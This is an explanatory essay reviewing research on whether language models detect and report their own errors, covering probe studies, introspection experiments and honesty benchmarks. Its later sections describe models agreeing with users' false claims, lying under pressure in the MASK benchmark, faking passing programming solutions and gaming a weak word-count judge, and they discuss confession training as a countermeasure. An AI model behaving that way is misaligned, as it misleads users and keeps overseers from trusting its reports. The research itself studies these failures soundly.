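Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and separately by how much it differed between users' right and wrong opinions. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same on both lists. Silencing those 13 raised agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%. The model's accuracy at judging isolated statements true or false barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Silencing other heads with equally strong outputs had a much smaller effect on the model's preference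 for agreeing.

The heads therefore help Gemma reject false claims from users, and something else supports its true/false judgements. The heads may contribute a tendency to reject claims rather than information that a claim is false. Pandey reports that the shared direction in Gemma promotes words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other.

The title makes a stronger claim, that the model registers the error even when it agrees. Silencing the heads can't establish this, because the added agreement came from claims Gemma had previously rejected. The relevant cases are the 28% it had already accepted. Pandey compared the accepted and rejected claims layer by layer. The model's leaning towards the right answer differed most between the two groups at layer 19, and the gap shrank by more than half by the final layer. Pandey takes this as a sign that later layers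 override a correct judgement, but if Gemma had detected the error equally well in both groups and overridden it in one, the gap should have appeared in the later layers.

The effect of silencing the heads also varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim before its shared heads were silenced, and silencing them lowered agreement by 61 points. Its true/false accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, so this isn't evidence that its knowledge survived. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads with averages had no clear effect (+3.5 points, interval −10 to +17). Removing the direction associated with sycophancy from the hidden states raised agreement by 10.5 points in that model and by 27 points in its successor, Llama-3.3-70B.

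Meta built the successor from the same base model with updated training, which cut agreement with false claims from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the shared heads remained the same. This fits Pandey's view that the training changed how the model used an existing signal, although the experiments do not trace what changed.

### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider what they just wrote. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training may have taught these models to act on the same evaluation that Gemma forms after an answer. If so, strengthening or weakening that signal should change how often these models backtrack.

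Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces and computed a direction from each model's hidden states 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked. Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" more often, but adding either one to the original model never made it backtrack. Training for reasoning apparently connected a direction that already existed in the original model to backtracking.

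The experiment does not show that this direction represents errors. The direction was active throughout the text, and it did not cleanly predict backtracking when used as a probe. Adding random noise also made "Wait" more common, though less than adding this direction did. Yuan and colleagues' probe direction does predict errors, but it has little demonstrated effect on what the model does.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, started from stated confidence instead. They studied three models with 32 billion parameters and asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer in its reasoning. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction.

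Adding this direction once, at the end of a sentence proposing an answer, lowered the probability that the next word would be one such as "Wait" or "But" by 0.22 to 0.34. Subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. The direction was about as effective as one built to separate the final proposal from earlier ones. The direction built from proposals, however, moved stated confidence only slightly. Steering continuously toward more confidence from a proposal in the middle of a trace reduced the number of later proposals by about 4.2, and steering toward less confidence increased it by about 4.8.

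This is good evidence that a signal related to confidence can influence whether a model rechecks its work. Without steering, its influence may be modest, because the rank correlation between stated confidence and stopping within a trace was only 0.22, out of a possible 0.57. Steering also changed accuracy little. In 84% to 89% of traces, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but repeated it so that it appeared five to nine times on average. Most of their rechecking therefore confirmed an answer they already had, so doing more or less of it would seldom change the result.

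### Which effects researchers have shown

The successful interventions changed what models said about an answer, or whether they reconsidered it, more reliably than they made answers right.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Behaviour that changed | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Hidden state just after the answer | Verdict on the answer | The model |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Consistency heads | Verdict on a solution | The researchers |
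| Pandey | Heads that respond to false claims | Agreement with the user | The user |
| Cheng and colleagues | Confidence direction | Backtracking and number of proposals | The model |
| Ward and colleagues | Direction found before backtracking | Use of "Wait" and "Hmm" | No link to errors shown |

No experiment has shown that the signal in finished mathematics solutions, which prompted much of the debate, reliably affects behaviour. The tests so far do not rule out an effect, because they measured only whether answers improved. A more suitable test would use wrong solutions in which the model did not mention its error, and right solutions to the same problems. Researchers would strengthen the signal in both and count how often the model raised a problem without being asked. If it did so more often in the wrong solutions, and random directions of equal strength had no such effect, the signal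 would be helping the model report its errors and not just making it more doubtful.

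## Whether an error signal amounts to awareness

Even if strengthening an error signal made a model admit its mistakes, people could still disagree about whether the model had been aware of them. "Aware" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Take a model that has written 197 for 14 × 14:

| Meaning of "aware of the error" | What would be true of the model | Evidence that bears on it |
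|---|---|---|
| The information guides behaviour | The signal makes the model recheck or revise 197 | Changing the signal and observing what the model does |
| The information is available for report | The model could say that 197 is wrong if a question called for it | Direct questions, and tests of which hidden states can influence reports |
| The model represents its own state as mistaken | Something in the model stands for "my calculation went wrong" | Tests of what the signal responds to and how later layers use it |
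| Conscious experience | There is something it is like for the model to notice the error | None of these methods without a theory of consciousness |

A probe could detect an error signal whether or not the model is aware in any of these ways. A model could register an error without representing itself as mistaken or experiencing anything.

Probe results can be evidence about experience only if a theory links experience to something measurable. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, hold that being conscious of information is having it available throughout the system for reasoning and report. On higher-order theories, a mind must instead represent its own states to be conscious. On theories that tie consciousness to biology, both global availability and self-representation could be irrelevant.

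### Two conditions for introspection

Most of the dispute concerns whether models represent their own states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in this strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

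Privileged access to its own hidden states is not enough to show that a language model is introspecting, because everything the model does depends on those states. A model that labels a film review as negative uses hidden states that carry the review's sentiment, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Accurate reports are not enough either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule could reliably detect tampering without representing the hidden state as a hidden state, much as a smoke alarm can sound without representing a fire.

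They compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Language models certainly do the first, and the question is whether they also do the second.

Singh and colleagues describe evidence that would strengthen the case for awareness, though they offer no decisive test. A signal that means "my processing has gone wrong" should respond to many kinds of failure. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probe did not transfer to science questions, which counts against such a signal in those models. Later processing should also use the signal as information about the model's own work, for instance to hedge or recheck. Finally, the signal should depend on the failure itself, not just on a cue that usually accompanies it. If a probe responds to unusual numbers,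 researchers could test it on correct answers that look unusual and wrong answers that look ordinary.

Privileged access is particularly hard to show for errors, because anyone who can multiply can see that 197 is wrong. A model that rejects 197 may have recalculated the product from the text, which another model could also do.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models for privileged access to their own knowledge. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that usually differed by about a word. A model's direct preference is the difference between the log-probabilities it gives the two sentences. They also asked each model which sentence was better and measured its preference from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its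 own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

After controlling for how similar two models were, Song and colleagues found no special relationship between a model's replies and its own probabilities. Their comparison included copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting values. The result concerns grammar and word prediction, so it does not rule out that a model has privileged access to its own evaluation of an answer. Ashuach and colleagues did find a small advantage for a model's own hidden states on factual questions, but their probes read those states directly rather than relying on the model's reports.

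### Predicting labels derived from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to test self-report directly in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and averaged its hidden states over each sentence. They measured how far each average lay along a chosen direction and converted the result into a label, 0 or 1. They then gave the model a series of labelled sentences and had it predict the label of a new one.

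One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states varied most. The model's predictions improved with more examples. They were most accurate for the moral direction, and among the principal components, they were more accurate for those that captured more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity, and called that part a "metacognitive space".

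The labels came from hidden states, but the model may have predicted them without using those states, by learning from the examples that sentences labelled 1 described bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which gave an arbitrary direction that was still a real property of the hidden states but no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it could have achieved by always choosing the more common label.

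For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's input layer, where each token's representation does not yet reflect its context. These classifiers did at least as well as the model. They found the same weakness in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a remembered fact against a contradictory claim. A classifier that received only two names, such as France and Rome, matched or beat the models. A model could similarly predict its own errors from the names in a question, without using anything it had computed about its answer.

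These controls show that the original experiments do not establish privileged access, but they do not show that the models lack it. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models are poor at reporting directions that capture little of the variation in their hidden states, and an arbitrary direction may be one of these. A model that cannot report such a direction may still be able to report doubt, just as a person may be able to report a doubt without being able to report the activity of a randomly chosen group of neurons.

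### Detecting an injected concept

The experiments in Lindsey (2025), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by changing the hidden states but not the text. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the direction on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

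At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 control trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before or while naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from having already written about the concept.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness sets four conditions on a model's report of its own state. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, the causal path must not pass through the model's earlier output, and the report must come from an internal representation of the state itself. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show the fourth directly, but argues for it indirectly. An injected "bread" direction could make a model say "bread", but answering "yes" when asked about an unexpected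 thought takes a further step. Lindsey calls the ability functional, unreliable and dependent on context, and says the results are not evidence about subjective experience.

Several controls address simpler explanations. Injection might make a model say "yes" to everything, so Lindsey injected the same concepts during questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and "yes" answers did not increase. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that injection can shift answers towards "yes" in other models. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought as an excuse to mention the concept. When Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

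Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether models detect errors. Lindsey set the model's reply to an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said no. They said yes more often when Lindsey had also injected the "bread" direction before the reply. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect, so the models' answers depended partly on hidden states from before the word appeared.

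This resembles one explanation of the brain's early response to errors, which is that it reflects a mismatch between the intended response and the actual one. Such a check could catch a planted word or an unlikely token selected by sampling. It would miss many ordinary mistakes, such as when a model wrongly computes 197 and then writes 197, because the output matches what the model computed.

### Pushing the model by prompt alone

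Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection involves privileged access, but question what the model detects. On every injection trial, someone had altered the activations and the model's state was unusual. To separate these two facts, they used a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations alone and put text such as "You are obsessed with X" before the question.

When models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they often called the gaslight trials injections. Gemma 3 27B did so on 48.5% of gaslight trials, compared with 10.9% of real injection trials and none of the control trials. The researchers then told models about both kinds of manipulation and let them choose among three answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one wording of the prompt:

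| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injection | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55% | 17% | 28% |

On injection trials, the model was about equally likely to choose either kind of manipulation, which fits a general sense that something was unusual. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a prompt manipulation, so it was somewhat sensitive to the difference. The rates varied widely between concepts, and the model performed near chance with the other wording.

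The experiment supports only the conclusion that these models' reports do not specifically track changes to their activations. Singh and colleagues point out that a genuine self-monitor could represent the content of its states without representing where that content came from, and that a simple detector could learn to recognise the mark of an injection. So neither passing nor failing the three-way test would settle whether a model represents its own states. Singh and colleagues also could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

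### What remains after the controls

Later experiments rule out the simplest detectors. A detector that measures only the size of a hidden state should respond equally to all directions of the same size, but Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that models did not. They gave models a fixed text with ten marked positions, injected a concept at one position or at none, and asked which position had changed. They read the answer from the probabilities of the first output token, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue.

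Three models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing would give 10%. With random directions of the same size, the models scored below chance. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so the scores are not representative of concepts in general.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rules out the possibility that Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts by reading a single direction. Such a detector could respond to one concept minus another, or to the reverse, but not to both. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both differences. Detection depended on early components that respond to injections and suppress later components that otherwise produce the answer "No". The base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the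 time, whether or not there was one.

Training to refuse requests also affected the reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that models have more introspective ability than they usually display. But refusal training may have made the model much less likely to report an injection mostly by raising its threshold for reporting, rather than by making it worse at detecting one. The rates after the removal correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, and so would the rates before it if the true false-alarm rate had been 0.1%.

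Zou and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can fail to report a change even when relevant information is present. Attention heads they call gate heads influenced whether the model reported any change, and others, called router heads, influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried information from the injection. The researchers caused this failure, but it shows how a model could register something without reporting it.

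Models often have only a vague sense of what they detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Lederman and Mahowald (2026), finds that models can notice that a concept has been injected without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald still find some evidence of introspection after their controls, though it depends heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) suggests that output probabilities contain more detail than sampled answers do. The probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, while identifying one of nine equally likely concepts perfectly would take 3.17 bits. A model with a similarly vague sense of its errors might doubt a solution without being able to say which step was wrong.

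An injection also differs from an error in that it makes a model's state unusual, whereas a misconception learned in training may produce the same state the model usually has when recalling a fact. A detector of unusual states would miss the confident, repeated errors that are also hardest to detect with probes.

### The case for a weaker standard

People may not meet the conditions that Singh and colleagues set. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know much of their own minds by interpreting themselves as they interpret others. Alex Byrne, another philosopher, suggests that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Similarly, a model could find out whether it was wrong about 14 × 14 by multiplying again. If such methods give people self-knowledge, a model should not fail the test merely because another reader could reach the same conclusion.

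Under this argument, awareness does not require privileged access, but it does require a representation of oneself. Someone who interprets their own behaviour still forms a belief about their own mind. But "197 is not the product of 14 and 14" is a belief about arithmetic, and a model could form it without representing itself as having made a mistake.

A functional view of second-order confidence also removes that requirement. Fleming and Daw's mathematics does not require a second-order system to have the concept of a belief or a mistake. If a language model's evaluation is partly independent of the process that produced the answer, varies with the answer's quality and drives checking, then it functions as an error monitor. The evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues traced in Gemma fits much of this description. Zou and colleagues take a similar view of injections, counting the detection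 of an unusual internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, does not rely on earlier output and is not a direct translation of the change into words.

The two sides partly mean different things by "second-order". Fleming and Daw use it to describe the relationship between two sources of evidence, while Singh and colleagues use it to describe what a representation is about. Kumaran and colleagues' results are good evidence of Fleming and Daw's kind in at least one model. They don't show whether the model also has Singh and colleagues' kind, because a state that means "this answer is poor" could produce the same verdicts as one that means "I answered poorly".

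If the functional view counts any evaluation that changes behaviour as awareness of an error, then a spellchecker that underlines a word and offers a replacement is also aware of errors. Defenders of the view can respond by requiring the evaluation to concern the system's own output and to affect several kinds of behaviour, such as verdicts, confidence and revision. Awareness then becomes a matter of degree, and experiments on what error signals do become more important than the argument over whether to call them awareness.

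### The dispute over animals

Animal researchers have faced the same problem and cannot ask their subjects anything. In 2001 Hampton let rhesus monkeys decline a memory test in exchange for a less attractive but guaranteed reward. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline, as if they knew when they remembered. Smith and colleagues described related evidence that animals respond adaptively to their own uncertainty.

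Carruthers replied in 2008 that such behaviour does not require thoughts about thoughts. A weak memory could give a monkey a weaker urge to take the test, so it would choose the certain reward without representing its memory as weak. This explanation parallels the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues describe. Better performance on Hampton's task could not refute this explanation.

In the same year Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to classify mixtures of two smells and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Many neurons fired as a mathematical model of confidence predicted, at different rates after right and wrong choices about the same mixture. Learned associations between smells and rewards could not easily explain this. When the reward was delayed, the rats were willing to wait longer for it after choices for which the model predicted more confidence.

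Singh and colleagues conclude from this history that progress required behavioural and neural evidence to converge. The convergence made it much harder to deny that animals have an internal measure of confidence. It gave less support to the claim that animals represent their own minds, since Kepecs and colleagues concluded that fairly simple computations could produce the confidence signal. Research on language models may follow the same course, with probes and interventions establishing that a model evaluates its answers but not whether it represents itself as having given them.

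### Whether awareness can go unreported

Dehaene and Naccache treat reportability as a key sign that distinguishes conscious from unconscious information in people. A person can be able to report something without doing so, so this criterion allows for unreported awareness. They also describe self-monitoring, which includes detecting one's own errors, as an internal report that need not lead to any behaviour. Lindsey notes that people who cannot speak or write presumably still introspect.

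The Anthropic researchers Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. For each layer ℓ of Claude Sonnet 4.5 they calculated:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J_ℓ measures how a small change to the hidden state at position t would alter the final layer at that position or a later one, t′, averaged over a thousand texts. Applying J_ℓ to a hidden state and converting the result into word scores shows which words the state generally makes the model more likely to say, whether or not it is about to say them. Each word corresponds to a direction, and the researchers call the part of the hidden state made up of a few of these directions the J-space.

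The J-space accounted for about 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but the model's reports depended mostly on it. When the researchers asked the model to think of an item and swapped the J-space part of its representation for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest of the representation instead, this happened in 5% of trials.

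Information can also guide behaviour from outside the J-space. While continuing a story set in the past, the model chose suitable verbs, but "past" did not appear among the words its hidden states disposed it to say. The word appeared once the researchers asked when the events took place. A model could similarly use information about an error while it writes, but have it in reportable form only after someone asks.

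If awareness means availability for report, these results make it coherent to say that a model can be aware of an error it doesn't mention. When Gemma gives a wrong trivia answer without comment but rejects it when asked, the information that the answer was wrong was either already available or became available because of the question. To tell which, researchers would have to look for words such as "wrong" in the J-space before asking.

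Errors that a model endorses are harder to count as cases of awareness. Answering "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct is normally evidence that the person or model was unaware of the error. To claim otherwise, researchers need a sign of awareness that does not depend on the disputed report. Psychologists use no-report methods, which study a mental process without asking people about it at the time. They must first establish, usually with the help of reports, that their measure indicates awareness.

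For a language model, the measure could be whether words for failure appear in the J-space. Researchers would first check that these words appear when the model readily admits an error. Then they would look for them after wrong answers that the model endorses, using right answers to the same questions as controls. Dehaene and Naccache call for tests of whether the J-space encodes confidence and error detection. The nearest result they cite is that "damn" and other words related to failure appeared there after Claude was told to suppress a thought and failed, which is a failure to follow an instruction rather than a wrong answer to a question.

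## What honest self-assessment requires

If a model believed its answer was wrong but said "Yes" when asked whether it was correct, the "Yes" would be dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending the listener to accept it. A model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest.

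A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for instance, nine in ten of the answers it rates at 90% are right. One wrong answer at 90% confidence is therefore not evidence of bad calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten such answers wrong. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

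Good calibration does not guarantee honesty. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them right, and internally classifies each one correctly as right or wrong. If it states 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but misreports its own assessment each time.

Ren and colleagues measured honesty and accuracy separately. They gave models a reason to say something false about a known fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. To find out what a model believed, they asked about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the neutral answers disagreed, they recorded no belief. Of the ten models whose rates they list, all from early 2025 or before, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of cases) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank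 correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

This method treats a model's belief as whatever it consistently says when it isn't pressured to say otherwise. If a model keeps answering 197 for 14 × 14 and endorses that answer when asked neutrally, then 197 is its belief, and the endorsement is not a lie, whatever a probe finds. The method also covers only false statements, so it would not count an unmentioned error as dishonest. Anyone who calls an endorsed error dishonest has to argue that hidden states can contain a belief that contradicts what the model consistently says.

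### Whether a hidden signal can be a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state, all of them matters of degree. The signal must be accurate on subjects the model should know about. It must be coherent, so that a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low score for "Paris is not in France". It must be uniform, meaning the same decoding method works across subjects. Finally, the model must use the signal to produce its output.

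Accuracy alone is weak evidence because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, often coincide with truth. Azaria and Mitchell's method was over 80% accurate when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it on common facts, but its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

Yuan and colleagues' error signal does poorly by these standards, since it failed on science questions and no experiment has shown that the models use it. Gemma's assessment of its trivia answers does better, because it affects the model's verdicts. But the assessment was favourable for most of Gemma's wrong answers, so if it is a belief, Gemma usually believed those answers were right.

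A state that a probe can read but the model never uses is therefore not a belief in this sense. A signal that affects some behaviour but not the report is harder to classify. For example, typists' fingers slowed after errors that the typists did not report. Such a signal at least partly meets the requirement of use, but it would be odd to call the typists liars, because whatever slowed their fingers was not available to them when they answered. A report can be dishonest only if the process that produces it has access to the belief it contradicts.

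### Four diagnoses of one wrong answer

Suppose a model answers 197 and states a confidence of 9 out of 10. At least four things could be going on:

| Inside the model | Is the 9 dishonest? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| It holds that 197 is wrong and says otherwise | Yes | Stop rewarding concealment |
| It has a signal of the error that its report cannot reach | No | Train the report to use the signal, or read the signal from outside |
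| The signal reaches the report, but the threshold for a low rating is badly set | No, though it misleads | Move the threshold |
| It has no signal of this error | No | A calculator, a search or another model |

A model that is misreporting should give a different answer when it has no reason to hide the error. If it still rates 197 at 9 when asked neutrally in several wordings, there is much less reason to think it is lying.

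When a model's self-report cannot draw on its internal error signal, its rating of 9 is sincere. The model is like a patient who says they feel fine while a blood test shows an infection. Better incentives would not help, because the model is not withholding anything.

A badly set threshold is harder to judge. If a model writes 9 for every question it would get right more than half the time, its 9 means less than a user would assume, but the model isn't contradicting its own assessment. A developer who knows how the model uses the scale can correct for this, as Villuri and colleagues did for yes/no answers with a single number. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training may cause some of this bias, because people who rate models' answers tend to prefer ones that don't express uncertainty.

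If the model has no signal of the error, 9 may even be the right confidence to state. A model that gets nine in ten such multiplications right should be about that confident, and it could learn only from outside information that this one is wrong.

### Asking again and asking differently

Asking in a separate step is the easiest remedy, and it works on some errors, as it did with Gemma's trivia answers. According to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), models can retract wrong answers but seldom do. Its probing and steering experiments indicate that a model's internal belief influences whether it retracts an answer, and that models fail to retract wrong answers they internally treat as correct. A separate question can bring out errors in answers the model already internally treats as doubtful, but it helps much less with other errors.

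A separate step is not always necessary either. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence along with each answer. The ratings predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three further attempts. These scores are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. When the researchers reworded the request for a rating of the same answers without changing its meaning, the ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a cut-off of 0.8 for accepting an answer, these shifts reversed 4% to 9% of decisions.

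The way researchers measure confidence can also create an apparent gap between what a model has computed and what it reports. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts:

| Measure of confidence | Mean AUROC |
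|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence seems to add information compared with the middle row, but to leave some out compared with the last row. Most of the change came from the instruction, and asking only for a short guess was enough to remove stated confidence's advantage. A researcher who finds that token probabilities beat stated confidence therefore has to check the prompt before concluding that the model cannot report the signal.

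Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models stated nearly the same confidence in correct answers as in plausible wrong answers from other models, and their ratings were biased towards their own wrong answers. Better wording is unlikely to fix this, because the problem seems to be the assessment itself.

Other self-ratings can predict a model's failures better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on six qualities besides confidence, including the effort a task took and their ability to do it. Using each model's most predictive rating instead of confidence raised the AUROC for predicting failure by 8 to 10 points on standard tasks and by 7 to 9 on hard ones. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results,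 but effort and ability were consistently the most predictive. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more useful for recall.

An effort rating may mainly reflect how hard the question was. In the same study, these ratings were also more informative than confidence when the models gave them before attempting the task, and so before there was any error to detect. The ratings are therefore useful for deciding which answers to check, but a model could give them without registering any particular mistake.

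### Training confidence to match correctness

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained the confidence itself. Their measure is not a number the model states. For open questions it is the probability of "Yes" in a yes/no check, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice questions they use the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. They trained Qwen3-4B on data from seven tasks in three ways, and tested it on the same tasks:

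| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Learning from correct examples | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Learning from preferred and rejected answers | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

A simplified case shows why the training method matters. Suppose a model cannot tell the right answers in a group from the wrong ones, and 70% of them are right. If it learns from labelled examples, its average penalty for giving "Yes" a probability of p is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. If it instead earns one point whenever it says the right word, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so the model learns to say "Yes" with certainty. Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident for a similar reason.

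Rescaling confidence within a task would not have changed the AUROC, so the rise means that the model's confidence became more informative about which answers were right. Part of the rise may reflect changes in the answers themselves. The researchers tested the model only on kinds of task it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the improvement carries over to other kinds.

More accurate confidence estimates are useful even for errors the model cannot fix alone. Xie and colleagues had the trained model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below 0.7. It did so for 58% of the questions and gained 18.75 percentage points, compared with 19.75 if it had always looked. The original model's confidence was usually close to 0 or 1, so raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions for which it looked up documents from 25% to 31%.

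### Training models to confess

None of this addresses a model that has learned to hide its failures because hiding them earns more reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for that case. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and what the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting a failure.

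*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model would not simply learn to deceive the second judge too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of faking a solution well enough to pass. Faking then has the higher expected reward. In the report, a cover story might also work half the time, but an honest admission is easy to verify because it points straight to the flaw. If the admission convinces the judge more than half the time, it gets more reward on average than the cover story.

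An experiment with a weak judge supports this. OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of exact lengths, graded by a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge increasingly accepted the claim. The same judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

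In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it then failed to confess. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its failures, compared with only about 7% if it misbehaved in 60% of cases.

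Almost all the missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. This is encouraging because it suggests that models rarely hid their mistakes deliberately. But it also limits how useful confessions are for catching ordinary errors, since a model that believes 197 is the correct answer won't report it as a mistake.

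Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, using a newer version of the method. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version was more likely to list the behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. If training had simply made the model more willing to confess, false confessions would have risen too, so the model probably became better at telling the two situations apart. The reward also encouraged thorough checking, so the model may have improved by checking more thoroughly, without becoming more honest.

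False confessions also need to be counted. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. One of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so some of the confessions to that trait may have been true.

A model's habit of admitting failure is unstable when training doesn't reward it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that already admitted many of its failures at an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it 20 times, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The share of problems solved ended between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They also saved a model halfway through training and continued training from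 that point ten times with different random sampling. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

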